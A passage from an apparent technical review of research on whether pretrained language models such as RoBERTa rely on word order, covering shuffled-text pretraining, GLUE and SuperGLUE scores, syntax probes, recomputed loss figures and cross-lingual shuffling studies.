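|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
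| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 56.1 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 79.4 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| CoLA | 52.5 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

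On the seven tasks scored by accuracy, the word-shuffled model averages only 3.3 points below the natural-order model, while the word-frequency model averages more than 18 points below. Most of the benefit of pre-training for these tasks therefore comes from seeing words alongside other words from the same sentence. Word frequencies alone contribute very little. A model trained on words drawn without regard to frequency does about as well as the word-frequency model or slightly better.

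Keeping short runs of words intact recovers some of the loss from shuffling, but how much depends on the task. Intact pairs raise the PAWS score from 89.7 to 93.5, recovering four fifths of the loss. On MNLI, pairs recover only about a quarter of the loss, and runs of four recover only a third. MNLI seems to benefit from relations between more distant words. With runs of four, the average gap from the natural-order score over the seven tasks shrinks to 1.3 points.

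The CoLA scores vary too much across fine-tuning runs to support strong conclusions. The natural-order model scored 52.5 with a standard deviation of 21, and the model trained with four-word sequences intact scored 35.3 with a standard deviation of 32. The word-shuffled model with varied seeds scored 50.1, almost as high as the natural-order model.

In the conference proceedings abstract, Sinha and colleagues attribute the success of masked language models "almost entirely" to higher-order co-occurrence. Another version of the paper says "mostly" instead.

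### The losses recomputed

Sinha and colleagues also correct their losses for chance. They define the relative loss as

(natural score − altered score) / (natural score − chance)

As a percentage, this is 100 − R. The printed values do not match the definition, however. Scores in the paper run from 0 to 100, but the calculation appears to have used chance values on a scale from 0 to 1. For QNLI, the printed loss is 3.7%, which is what one gets by subtracting 0.5 instead of 50:

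3.40 / (92.45 − 0.5) = 3.7%

3.40 / (92.45 − 50) = 8.0%

Repeating the same mistake gives the other printed losses for the word-shuffled model, apart from small rounding differences. The mistake does not affect CoLA because its chance score is zero.

| Task | Loss as printed (%) | Corrected loss (%) | R | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.3 | 0.6 | 99.4 | 96 |
| MNLI | 3.6 | 6.5 | 93.5 | 76 |
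| SST-2 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 92.4 | 68 |
| MRPC | 3.4 | 7.8 | 92.2 | 84 |
| QNLI | 3.7 | 8.0 | 92.0 | 87 |
| PAWS | 5.1 | 10.8 | 89.2 | 87 |
| RTE | 7.0 | 21.8 | 78.2 | 74 |
| CoLA | 40.7 | 40.7 | 59.3 | 59 |

The printed MNLI figure appears to average two test sets, one with the same genres as the training data and one with different genres. If so, the corrected loss is 5.9%. The PAWS loss printed for the model with intact pairs seems to be a separate error. It is given as 9.1%, but the model scores less than one point below the natural-order model, and the correct figure is 2.2%.

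The correction roughly doubles most of the losses and triples the loss on RTE. The main finding still holds, since the word-shuffled model keeps more than 90% of above-chance accuracy on five of the eight tasks. But CoLA is no longer the only task with a double-digit loss.

Because R gives credit for what fine-tuning alone can achieve, the last column of the table uses a stricter baseline, the word-frequency model, which trained on the same amount of text without any co-occurrence. It shows how much of the gap between the word-frequency model and the natural-order model the word-shuffled model closes:

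100 × (word-shuffled − word-frequency) / (natural-order − word-frequency)

On SST-2, R is 92, but the word-frequency model alone scores 83.2. Pre-training on natural text raises that score by 10.6 points, and pre-training on shuffled text raises it by 7.2, or 68% as much. On MNLI the figure is 76%. Most of the benefit of pre-training still comes from unordered co-occurrence, but the remaining quarter to a third is hard to call "almost" nothing.

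### Order learned during fine-tuning

The fine-tuning sentences had natural word order, so the word-shuffled model could still learn about order during fine-tuning. To measure how much this mattered, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences but still tested on natural ones.

This lowered the word-shuffled model's score from 82.6 to 79.9 on MNLI and from 89.1 to 87.8 on QNLI. These networks never trained on a normally ordered sentence, yet they kept 88% and 89% of the above-chance accuracy that the natural-order model reached with normal fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than the main comparison provides that a network can do well on MNLI and QNLI with hardly any knowledge of word order.

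On PAWS, by contrast, shuffling the fine-tuning data lowered the word-shuffled model's score from 89.7 to 73.3 and the natural-order model's from 94.5 to 72.0, with large variation between runs. Most of the word-shuffled model's success on PAWS therefore depends on word order it learned from the task data. A high score on such a task after shuffled pre-training shows that the model did not need to learn word order during pre-training, but the task may still require it.

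After fine-tuning on shuffled text, the natural-order model did worse than the word-shuffled model on RTE, MRPC and CoLA. Its RTE score fell from 73.6 to 57.9, while the word-shuffled model scored 65.7. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the natural-order model represents shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so what it learns from shuffled sentences does not carry over to normal ones. If so, natural-order pre-training makes the model sensitive to word order even when its test scores barely depend on that sensitivity.

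If fine-tuning can make up for missing word order, it should do so best when there is plenty of task data. The performance drops from shuffling roughly fit this: 0.6% on QQP, which has about 400,000 question pairs, 10.8% on PAWS, which has about 49,000 training pairs, and 21.8% on RTE, which has about 2,500 examples. Because the tasks also differ in other ways, Sinha and colleagues varied the amount of data within each task. They fine-tuned on blocks of examples that grew from 64 to 10,000 and summed the loss on examples the model had not yet trained on. A model that needs fewer examples to do well has a lower total loss. The natural-order model had the lowest total on every task, and its lead was large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. On PAWS, its lead was greatest at the start and shrank as the shuffled models trained on more examples.

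Word order also starts to matter late in pre-training. When Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the natural-order model, its scores rose quickly over the first 20 to 25 epochs of pre-training, but on some tasks it overtook the shuffled models only after 30 to 50. This agrees with Rende, Gerace and colleagues' finding that such networks learn simple interactions first, although we can't tell from a task score which interactions a network has just learned.

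### A possible shortcut in PAWS

Sinha and colleagues used the part of PAWS made from Wikipedia sentences, not the part made from Quora questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, 44.2% of the Wikipedia pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" scores about 55.8. The no-position, word-frequency and random-start models all score within three points of that, so they have learned almost nothing. The word-shuffled model's loss is 12.4% when measured from 55.8 instead of 50.

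Its score of 89.7 is less surprising given an earlier result. Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN, a network with only 590,000 weights, on the same Wikipedia pairs. DIIN had no pre-training beyond its ready-made word vectors, which were based on co-occurrence counts. It scored 88.6 on the test pairs, compared with 90.4 for BERT. The comparison with 89.7 is approximate because Sinha and colleagues report scores on a different set of held-out pairs. Evidently, a network that can compare words and their surroundings across two sentences can learn most of the PAWS task from its training data.

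The model may not be learning grammar. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, looked for a cue in the Quora part. For each pair, they found the first word that had changed places between the two sentences, counted how many positions it had moved, and divided by the length of the longer sentence. In "can a bad person become good" and "can a good person become bad", the word "bad" moves from third to sixth place, a relative distance of 3/6, or 0.5. Pairs with short distances were more often paraphrases, and pairs with long distances usually were not. A simple classifier given only this number scored 71.3%, compared with 80.1% for fine-tuned BERT and 90.8% for fine-tuned RoBERTa.

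The cue is weaker than the 71.3% figure makes it look, because only 31.3% of the pairs in the Quora part are paraphrases, so always answering "no" would score about 68.7%. Always answering "no" might score even higher on the 677 pairs that Yu and Ettinger used for testing. A bag-of-words model that tends to call such pairs paraphrases got only 29.0% of them right, which suggests that about 71% are not paraphrases. Yu and Ettinger also point out that the fine-tuned models' answers followed the same pattern as the labels, with more "no" answers at longer distances, but a model that understood every sentence would show that pattern too.

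Their stronger evidence comes from checking whether the models' representations agreed with people's ratings of similarity in meaning for pairs such as "law school" and "school law". If the models succeeded on PAWS because they had learned more about how word order changes meaning, fine-tuning on PAWS should have improved this agreement. Instead, for most models, the agreement fell slightly at many layers. Two-word phrases are a narrow test, but the result doesn't support the idea that training on PAWS teaches networks to combine word meanings.

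The word-shuffled model has position embeddings, so it could use the distance a word has moved as a cue, while the no-position model could not. The word-shuffled model may therefore have scored higher (89.7 versus 57.2) either because it learned during fine-tuning what English word order means or because it learned to compare positions. Yu and Ettinger measured the cue only in the Quora part, so its strength in the Wikipedia part is uncertain.

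### Harder tasks

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) tested the same pre-trained models on WinoGrande and on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The table gives averages of three runs. The scores for MultiRC, ReCoRD and CommitmentBank are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The other scores are accuracies.

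| Task | What the network has to decide | Natural-order | Word-shuffled | Word-frequency | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Which of several answers to a question about a text are right | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.6 | 89 |
| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a statement about a news story | 73.5 | 61.1 | 31.0 | 71 |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 61.6 | 59.7 | 56.1 | 65 |
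| CommitmentBank | Whether a writer is committed to the truth of a clause | 88.2 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 62 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 67.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 56 |
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a text is yes or no | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 52 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two candidates fills a blank | 62.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 36 |
| Winograd schemas | Whom or what a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.1 | Below 0 |

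The word-shuffled model is less than two points behind on COPA and MultiRC. On the other six tasks it is 8.1 points behind on average, compared with 3.3 on the tasks that Sinha and colleagues used. Ravishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of inference the six tasks require, which they consider more sensitive to context.

Some of the tasks where the word-shuffled model does well are weak evidence that order is unnecessary. On COPA, the natural-order model is only 11.6 points above chance, so shuffling could not lower the score much. On MultiRC, the result depends on the measure. If a model must get every answer to a question right, the natural-order model scores 21.9 and the word-shuffled model 15.0.

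ReCoRD has the largest drop in points, from 73.5 to 61.1, but it also has the widest range of scores. The word-frequency model scores only 31.0, so the word-shuffled model closes 71% of the gap between 31.0 and 73.5, slightly more than on SST-2. Co-occurrence evidently helps a great deal with finding the missing name.

WinoGrande and the Winograd schemas provide the clearest evidence that word order matters. On WinoGrande, R is 100 × 5.7 / 12.9, or 44. On the Winograd schemas, the word-shuffled model scores no higher than the no-position model (63.1) and slightly lower than the word-frequency model, so pre-training on co-occurrence gave it no measurable advantage.

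Ravishankar and colleagues discuss an example that shows why: "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The person who failed to convince is Sid, because someone who explains a theory is trying to convince the listener. A reader has to know that Sid did the explaining to work this out. Swapping the names changes the answer to Mark but leaves the bag of words the same. Co-occurrence can connect "explained" with "convince", but it cannot show who did the explaining. Some schemas are less balanced, with one candidate fitting the context better than the other.

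How the datasets were built probably matters as well. ReCoRD and WinoGrande were filtered to remove examples that simple cues could solve, and Ravishankar and colleagues argue that this forces models to rely at least partly on word order. MNLI and SST-2 were not filtered this way. Part of the difference between the two sets of results may therefore come from how many easy examples each dataset contains, rather than from how much ordinary language use depends on word order.

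Longer intact runs help here too. On WinoGrande, the score rises from 55.7 for single words to 57.6 for pairs and 59.5 for runs of four, still 3.4 points below the natural-order model. On CommitmentBank, intact pairs alone raise the score from 79.7 to 86.6, close to the natural-order model's 88.2.

### Pairs, larger groups and position

Shuffling a sentence preserves which words occur together, both in pairs and in larger groups, so when the word-shuffled model does well, pairs alone might be responsible. Testing this would require pre-training another model on text that has the natural frequency of each pair but no further structure, and comparing it with the word-shuffled model.

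The no-position model shows that access to co-occurrence is not enough by itself. It trained on natural sentences, with all their co-occurrences, but scored almost 18 points lower on average than the natural-order model. On MNLI it did worse than a network without pre-training. It was also the worst of the main models at filling gaps in ordinary Wikipedia text, worse even than the word-frequency model.

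One reason is that RoBERTa receives passages, not single sentences. When the words are shuffled within each sentence, position still indicates roughly which words belong to the same sentence, because those words are close together. Without positions, a passage of several sentences becomes one large bag of words, and "dog" is no nearer to "chased" than to a word five sentences away. All the masks in the passage also become identical inputs, so the network has to make the same prediction for every mask, of which a full passage has about 60.

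The passage-shuffled model helps measure this effect because its text also mixes words from different sentences, but it has position embeddings. On average, it scores about 10 points below the natural-order model, roughly midway between the word-shuffled and no-position models. Knowing which words share a sentence therefore seems to matter a good deal, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the no-position model scores almost 8 points lower than the passage-shuffled one.

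Some of the remaining difference probably comes from fine-tuning, when only a model with position embeddings can learn word order. But adding the embeddings just before fine-tuning is not enough. When Ravishankar and colleagues did this to the no-position model, its scores improved only on MNLI, where adding random noise also produced a slight gain. A network apparently has to learn to use positions during pre-training, even if the words are in the wrong order.

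A more basic limit of comparing scores is that two networks can get the same score by different means. The word-shuffled model's results show that a network can do well on MNLI without learning natural word order in pre-training, but the natural-order model may still use grammar to reach its answers. Shuffling also leaves some grammatical information in place. The bag {the, dogs, were, chased, by, a, cat} contains a plural noun, a plural verb and the word "by", which together suggest a passive sentence with the dogs as its subject. A network could learn a good deal from such clues without knowing the word order.

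### Removing co-occurrence instead of order

A more direct way to compare the two kinds of information is to remove each in turn. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) does this to test syntactic bootstrapping, the idea that children learn verbs partly from the sentence structures in which they appear. Verbs like "think" and "want" are hard to learn by watching what happens when someone says them, because thinking and wanting can't be seen. But a verb that can take a clause, as in "see if Granny's home", may well describe something mental.

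Zhu and colleagues trained small versions of RoBERTa and of GPT-2, which predicts the next word, on about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children. They left one version of the text unaltered and shuffled another with Sinha and colleagues' program. In a third version, they kept the main verb of each sentence but replaced the nouns, adjectives, adverbs and other verbs around it with random words of the same part of speech. "You can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built". The sentence structure remains, but "eat" no longer appears with "supper".

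The RoBERTa models had to fill in the missing verb in about 110,000 natural sentences. Both changes made the models worse, but shuffling did more damage than replacing the surrounding words. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with nouns, replacing the surrounding words did more damage. GPT-2 showed the same reversal in a test where it had to choose the original sentence over one with the wrong word.

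The reversal suggests that verbs depend more on structure and nouns more on the words they occur with. If shuffling had hurt both verbs and nouns more than the other change did, it might simply have destroyed more information, since the two changes are hard to compare in size. Shuffling also hurt mental verbs, such as "think" and "want", more than physical ones, such as "push" and "eat". In GPT-2, accuracy fell by 9 points for the mental verbs and 5 for the physical ones.

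Two features of the design make shuffling look more harmful than Sinha and colleagues found it to be. First, the models were not fine-tuned, so those trained on shuffled text were first exposed to natural word order in the test, while those trained on text with replaced words had already been exposed to it in training. Second, the replacement left pronouns and function words in place, which preserved some co-occurrences as well as structure. In "can you tell me more", for example, "me" still appears next to "tell". Even so, the study shows that the importance of word order depends on which words one tests, and a single score for a whole task does not reveal this.

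### Degrees of shuffling in ten languages

Sinha and colleagues studied only English, where readers rely heavily on word order to tell who did what to whom. They asked whether languages with freer word order would behave differently. In Czech, for example, noun endings mark the subject and object, so all six orders of the Czech for "the robot paints the cat" are grammatical and have the same basic meaning.

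Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, compared ten European languages, using speeches from the European Parliament. Instead of choosing between natural and shuffled text, they varied the amount of shuffling continuously. They gave each possible order of a sentence's words the probability

P(order) = exp(−θ d) / Z

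where d is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring words that restores the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The number θ sets the strength of the preference for the original order. For "dog bites man" with θ = 1, the original order has a probability of 49%, each order one swap away has 18%, each order two swaps away has 7%, and the full reversal, three swaps away, has 2%. When θ is zero, all six orders are equally likely. When it is negative, reversed orders become more likely.

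For each sentence length, Mayer Martins and colleagues drew one order from this distribution and applied it to every sentence of that length. The fixed seed, a possible loophole in Sinha and colleagues' study, is deliberate here. Drawing a new order for every sentence would add randomness and make the text harder for any learner to predict. Fixed rearrangements leave the amount of information in the text almost unchanged, so a change in the score reflects how well the model handles the new order.

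They trained small models to predict the next token and measured their surprisal, the average −log probability of the correct token. In every language, surprisal was highest when the word order was close to fully irregular. Reversing whole sentences made little difference, so these models depend on word order being regular rather than on its being the natural order of the language. Contrary to prediction, the languages with freer word order (Czech, Latvian, Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish) were no less affected as a group than English, French, Portuguese, Danish and Swedish (p = 0.55).

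Vocabulary statistics, including the share of the text made up by the hundred most common words, word length and the number of different words, predicted the differences much better. When Mayer Martins and colleagues left out each language in turn and predicted its surprisal from the other nine, these statistics explained 97% of the variance overall. The result is promising, but it comes from only ten languages, all European, so it may not hold generally. Measures of complex word forms mattered most when the order was highly irregular, which fits the idea that endings can convey some of the information that word order usually does.

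The results do not carry over directly to masked language models. A left-to-right model has no access to a sentence's length until the sentence ends, so it cannot identify which fixed rearrangement was used before then. A masked model receives the whole sentence and may handle irregular order more easily, as Mayer Martins and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured prediction, not performance on tasks. But shuffling also hurt prediction in the RoBERTa models, whose perplexity on ordinary text rose steadily as the intact runs in their training text became shorter, even though their QQP scores hardly changed. Word order clearly helps a network predict words, but many of the classification tasks depend little on it.

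## Probes of grammar and word order

Researchers can probe a network before any fine-tuning to estimate how much grammar it learned in pre-training, which task scores alone do not show. Sinha and colleagues ran two kinds of probe on their natural-order and word-shuffled models and got conflicting results.

### Two kinds of probe

A *trained probe* is a small classifier that takes the network's vectors as input. Researchers freeze the network, run annotated sentences through it, and train the classifier to predict the annotations. In dependency parsing, a common task, the probe links each word to its head, the word it depends on. In "the cats near the dog sleep", "cats" depends on "sleep" because it is the subject, and "dog" depends on "cats" because it belongs to the phrase that describes them. The score is the percentage of words that the probe links to the right head.

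A *direct probe* involves no training. It hides one word and compares the probabilities the network gives to a correct and an incorrect candidate. For "the cats near the dog ___", the candidates could be "sleep" and "sleeps". If the network gives 6% to "sleep" and 1% to "sleeps", the answer counts as correct, even if another word has a higher probability than both. Sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail are the most common test of syntax in language models, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

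Swapping the nouns gives "the dog near the cats ___", which has the same visible words but needs "sleeps". A network that uses only the bag of words gives both sentences the same probabilities, so it gets one right and one wrong. A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gets both wrong. To get both right, a network has to use word order to identify the subject.

### Trained probes

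Sinha and colleagues trained dependency parsing probes on almost 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text. They also used SentEval, a set of ten tests in which a classifier uses the network's last layer to answer a question about a sentence. The table gives results for parsing and four of the SentEval tests, and includes a model whose training text kept pairs of neighbouring words intact.

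| What the probe has to find | Natural-order | Intact pairs | Word-shuffled | Word-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of each word, with a small neural network as probe | 87.0 | 84.7 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Head of each word, with a linear probe | 66.5 | 64.7 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places (BigramShift) | 81.8 | 75.4 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 70.9 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
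| Which phrases make up the sentence at the top level | 78.3 | 74.3 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| Whether the object is singular or plural | 75.9 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 66.6 |

A model pre-trained on shuffled sentences scores 79.4 on the parsing probe, and Sinha and colleagues describe their shuffled models as doing surprisingly well on such probes. The word-frequency model scores 80.1, even though its training text had neither word order nor co-occurrence and so gave it almost no opportunity to learn which words depend on which. Its vectors still indicate which words a sentence contains and where they are, because the probe's sentences are in natural order and the model has position embeddings. From thousands of annotated examples, the probe can learn for itself that "the" usually depends on a noun shortly after it. Most of the 80 points therefore probably come from the probe's own training.

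The parsing result counts against the co-occurrence explanation. Natural pre-training raises the score 6.9 points above the word-frequency baseline, while pre-training on shuffled sentences adds nothing. Keeping word pairs intact during shuffling recovers about two thirds of the difference. The BigramShift results are similar, with co-occurrence adding only one point and natural text adding 24.

Co-occurrence helps when the answer depends more on which words are present. The word-shuffled model beats the natural-order model on the object test, possibly in part because its last layer retains more information about individual words. On the task of identifying which word from a fixed list a sentence contained, the probe scored 64.0 with the word-shuffled model and 31.8 with the natural-order model.

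*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Its control task for parsing randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. "Dog" might always link to the last word, for example. No network could have learned these random assignments from ordinary text, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its rule. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real parsing task minus its score on the control task.

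They tested probes on ELMo, a network slightly older than BERT. A small neural probe scored 92.3 on real parsing links and 93.0 on random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix of weights, got 89.0 and 82.4. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe and a neural one scored 97.2 and 97.3, but on the control task they scored 71.2 and 92.8. A high control score shows that a probe can memorise a task, but not that it memorised the real one. The word-frequency model is a useful complement because it removes grammar from the network's training instead of from the labels.

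The differences between the models nearly disappear with a strong enough probe. When Sinha and colleagues used a full-scale parser, it scored 95.4 with the natural-order model, 95.9 with the word-shuffled model and 95.8 with the word-frequency model. They concluded that the parser does most of the learning, and noted that it performs about as well without BERT's vectors.

### Direct probes

Sinha and colleagues took the sentences for their direct probes from three earlier studies. Linzen and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia with at least one noun between the subject and the verb. Marvin and Linzen constructed pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to test particular rules. Gulordava and colleagues replaced words with random ones of the same part of speech and form, so their sentences are grammatical but meaningless. Chance performance is a score of 50 on all three sets.

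| Sentences | Natural-order | Word-shuffled | Word-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Gulordava and colleagues | 68.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 |
| Marvin and Linzen, all | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |
| – simple agreement | 95.3 | 86.0 | 50.0 |
| – across a prepositional phrase | 89.9 | 70.3 | 50.0 |
| – across an object relative clause | 90.0 | 60.2 | 50.0 |

On the Wikipedia sentences, the word-shuffled model keeps only 22% of the natural-order model's above-chance accuracy, compared with more than 90% on most of the classification tasks. It keeps 54% on the Marvin and Linzen pairs. The breakdown suggests that it does better there because simple sentences such as "the cats sleep" have only one noun, so the bag of words is enough to choose the verb. Accuracy falls when a phrase or clause with another noun comes between the subject and the verb. A good score on simple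 agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar.

These accuracies overstate how well the weaker models do, since a tiny difference in probability counts as much as a large one. On Wikipedia sentences with one intervening noun, the natural-order model gave the correct verb a probability that was on average 25 percentage points higher than that of the incorrect one, compared with 0.08 points for the word-shuffled model.

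The word-frequency model's score of 65.4 should be treated with caution for the same reason. Of the 257 sentences with four intervening nouns, 206 have a singular verb, so always choosing the singular would score 80.2. The word-frequency model scored 80.0. Sinha and colleagues repeated examples until singular and plural were equally common, but the model still scored 76.3 on these sentences, which they attribute to the model's extremely low probabilities.

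The natural-order and word-shuffled models show no clear difference on the nonsense sentences, but each model's score varied by more than 11 points between pre-training runs. The natural-order model scored much lower on these sentences than on ordinary ones, which could mean that it also relies partly on familiar word combinations, or just that it handles nonsense badly.

### Why the results differ

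The two kinds of probe give weight to different parts of a sentence. "The cats near the dog sleep" has five links, one for each word except the main verb, which has no head. A parser that gets every link right except the one between "cats" and "sleep" scores 80%, but that link determines the form of the verb. Direct probes test only this kind of choice, and they don't train a classifier, which could learn the rule from labelled examples.

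A trained probe can show that a network's vectors contain some information, provided that suitable controls rule out the possibility that the probe learned the task itself, but it can't show that the network uses that information. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of parsing probe on each of 32 models, seven of them encoders. They tested whether the results were related to the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. For encoders, they scored each sentence by masking each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the original words.

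The best-known of the three probes explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. For subject–verb agreement, it explained less than 1%. Agarwal and colleagues then checked whether the probe found the link that should determine the right answer for each pair, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of four difficult sets of sentences, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model got the pair right only 40–60% of the time for most models. They conclude that direct comparisons are still the better measure of a model's syntactic ability.

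A direct probe can miss information too, because a word's probability also depends on its frequency, its meaning and what else could fill the gap. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a trained probe with very little capacity to learn a task by itself. They averaged a model's vectors for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, then classified new sentences by the direction from one average to the other:

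θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

Li and Kim fitted a linear probe on examples from the linguistics literature and tested it on BLiMP, using 25 models that predict the next token. The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · x is positive, where θ is the fitted direction and x is the sentence's centred vector. It worked on 13% of BLiMP's 67 test sets for the smallest model and 94% for the best one. Fitting it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones lowered average accuracy by at most 3.2 points, so the probe was not merely detecting probable sentences. Some contrasts were clearer in the vectors and others in the models' probabilities.

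The word-shuffled model's low direct scores therefore do not prove that it has no grammatical information. The probe is also its first exposure to natural sentences, a handicap that fine-tuning would remove. The direct probes do show that pre-training on shuffled sentences, unlike pre-training on natural text, did not teach the model to make verbs agree with distant subjects.

### Traces of order in shuffled models

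A network trained on shuffled text may still learn something about word order. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to tell which of two words came first in a natural sentence from their last-layer vectors. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 81.5% of the time for the natural-order model, 66.0% for the word-shuffled model and 50.4% for the no-position model. With 10,000 examples, its accuracy for the word-shuffled model rose to 71.8%. A second probe predicted the position in the sentence of words that had not appeared in its training data. It explained 68% of the variance for the natural-order model, 60% for the word-shuffled model and 3% for the no-position model.

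Ravishankar and colleagues take this as evidence that shuffled models contain substantial information about the original order. But the test sentences were in natural order, and position embeddings encode each word's position. If that information is still present in the last layer, the classifier can recover it even if the network has learned nothing about English word order. Testing the word-frequency model, which also has position embeddings, would have helped distinguish the two possibilities.

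The position embeddings are better evidence that something in the shuffled text made position useful. They start out random, but after training on shuffled sentences they form a regular pattern, in which the similarity of two embeddings depends on how far apart their positions are. To find the cause, Ravishankar and colleagues trained much smaller versions of RoBERTa on 100,000 sentences and identified three ways that information about order can remain after shuffling.

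One source of order information in the shuffled text is the timing of the shuffle. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokeniser split them into pieces, so the pieces of a word such as "flightless" stay together and in the right order. From this, the network can learn to attend to neighbouring tokens. In the small models, shuffling before segmentation produced a banded pattern in the position embeddings, like the one in the full-size models, but shuffling afterwards did not. The word-shuffled model also tended to attend to adjacent tokens from its first layer on. The small models probably exaggerate the effect, because their vocabulary has only 5,000 entries and splits more words.

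Neighbours that stay together by chance are another source, especially in short sentences. "Dog bites man" has only two orders in which every word moves, "bites man dog" and "man dog bites", and each preserves one of the original pairs. On average, 30% of neighbouring pairs survive in a four-word sentence and about 5% in a 20-word sentence. Longer runs rarely survive. Sinha and colleagues compared a million shuffled sentences with the originals using BLEU, an overlap score that reaches 1 for identical text. The score was 0.49 when they counted single words and pairs, and 0.04 when they counted runs of up to four words. The first score overstates how much word order survives, since shuffling always preserves the single words.

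The last leak, which remains even when words are shuffled after segmentation, comes from the relationship between sentence length and vocabulary. The two are related partly because genres differ in both and partly because of formulas such as "thank you". Only longer sentences have a twentieth word, so a position can be a clue to the kinds of words around it. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this on two artificial corpora. In one, they drew words at random from the whole corpus but kept the original sentence lengths, and the position embeddings developed no pattern. In the other, they split the vocabulary in half and drew 80% of the words in short sentences from one half and 80% of those in long sentences from the other. A pattern appeared, even though the words within each sentence were in random order.

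If the leaks mostly carry information about neighbouring words, the word-shuffled model should encode nearby grammatical links better than distant ones. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with a bilinear parsing probe, grouping the links by the distance between a word and its head. The word-shuffled model came closest to the natural-order model on links between adjacent words. The no-position model fell further behind almost steadily as the distance grew. Hewitt and Liang found that a bilinear probe can learn a good deal of parsing by itself, but that does not easily explain why the two models differ in this way.

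### How far the leaks weaken the original conclusion

The leaks mean that the word-shuffled model is not a pure test of unordered co-occurrence. Some of its success could come from a learned preference for neighbouring tokens, which would help when the model is fine-tuned on natural sentences. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the same models on word analogies and found only slight differences between the natural and shuffled ones. It also lists incomplete shuffling as a possible but unconfirmed explanation.

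Sinha and colleagues varied the random seeds to check whether networks were learning to undo a fixed rearrangement, but all three leaks remain: word pieces stay together, some neighbouring words in short sentences stay adjacent, and sentence length predicts vocabulary. Sinha and colleagues also reported only task scores for the model with varied seeds, so there are no probe results to compare.

Other comparisons limit how much the leaks can explain. The word-frequency corpus also consists of whole words that the tokeniser splits later, so it preserves the order of word pieces too, but the model trained on it scores far below the word-shuffled one on the classification tasks. Order within words therefore cannot produce the good scores without co-occurrence, although the two might produce them together. The leaked order is also too weak to support much grammar, judging by the 59.0 on Wikipedia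 agreement and the one-point gain on BigramShift. A decisive test would be to pre-train a full-size model on text shuffled after segmentation and then fine-tune it on the same tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues' small models were not meant for fine-tuning.

A network might also reconstruct natural order without any leak, since the words in a sentence often fit together in only a few plausible ways. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested how well GPT-2 could predict the next word if the order of the preceding words were unknown, and found that the unordered words carry almost as much information as the ordered sequence. However, GPT-2 learned from ordered text, so it can distinguish plausible English arrangements from implausible ones. A network trained only on shuffled text has much less basis for this. Sinha and colleagues add that reconstruction would at best recover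 the most likely order, whereas syntax concerns the actual order.

In sentences like "man bites dog", the words alone suggest the wrong grammatical roles. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn’t care about word order*, found that BERT's early layers mostly reflect the words themselves, but that word order is crucial to how its later layers represent words in atypical roles.

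## Experiments with artificial languages

In natural text, nobody knows the true probability of a word in its context, because most long contexts occur only once in a corpus. The corpus shows which word filled the gap but not how likely the others were. This makes it hard to tell whether word order adds little information or a network has failed to learn it. With an artificial language, researchers write the rules that generate the sentences, so they can calculate what an ideal predictor would predict with or without word order. Rende, Gerace and colleagues also relied on knowing the rules behind their data when they trained networks on sequences whose tokens interacted only in groups of four.

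### A grammar with known probabilities

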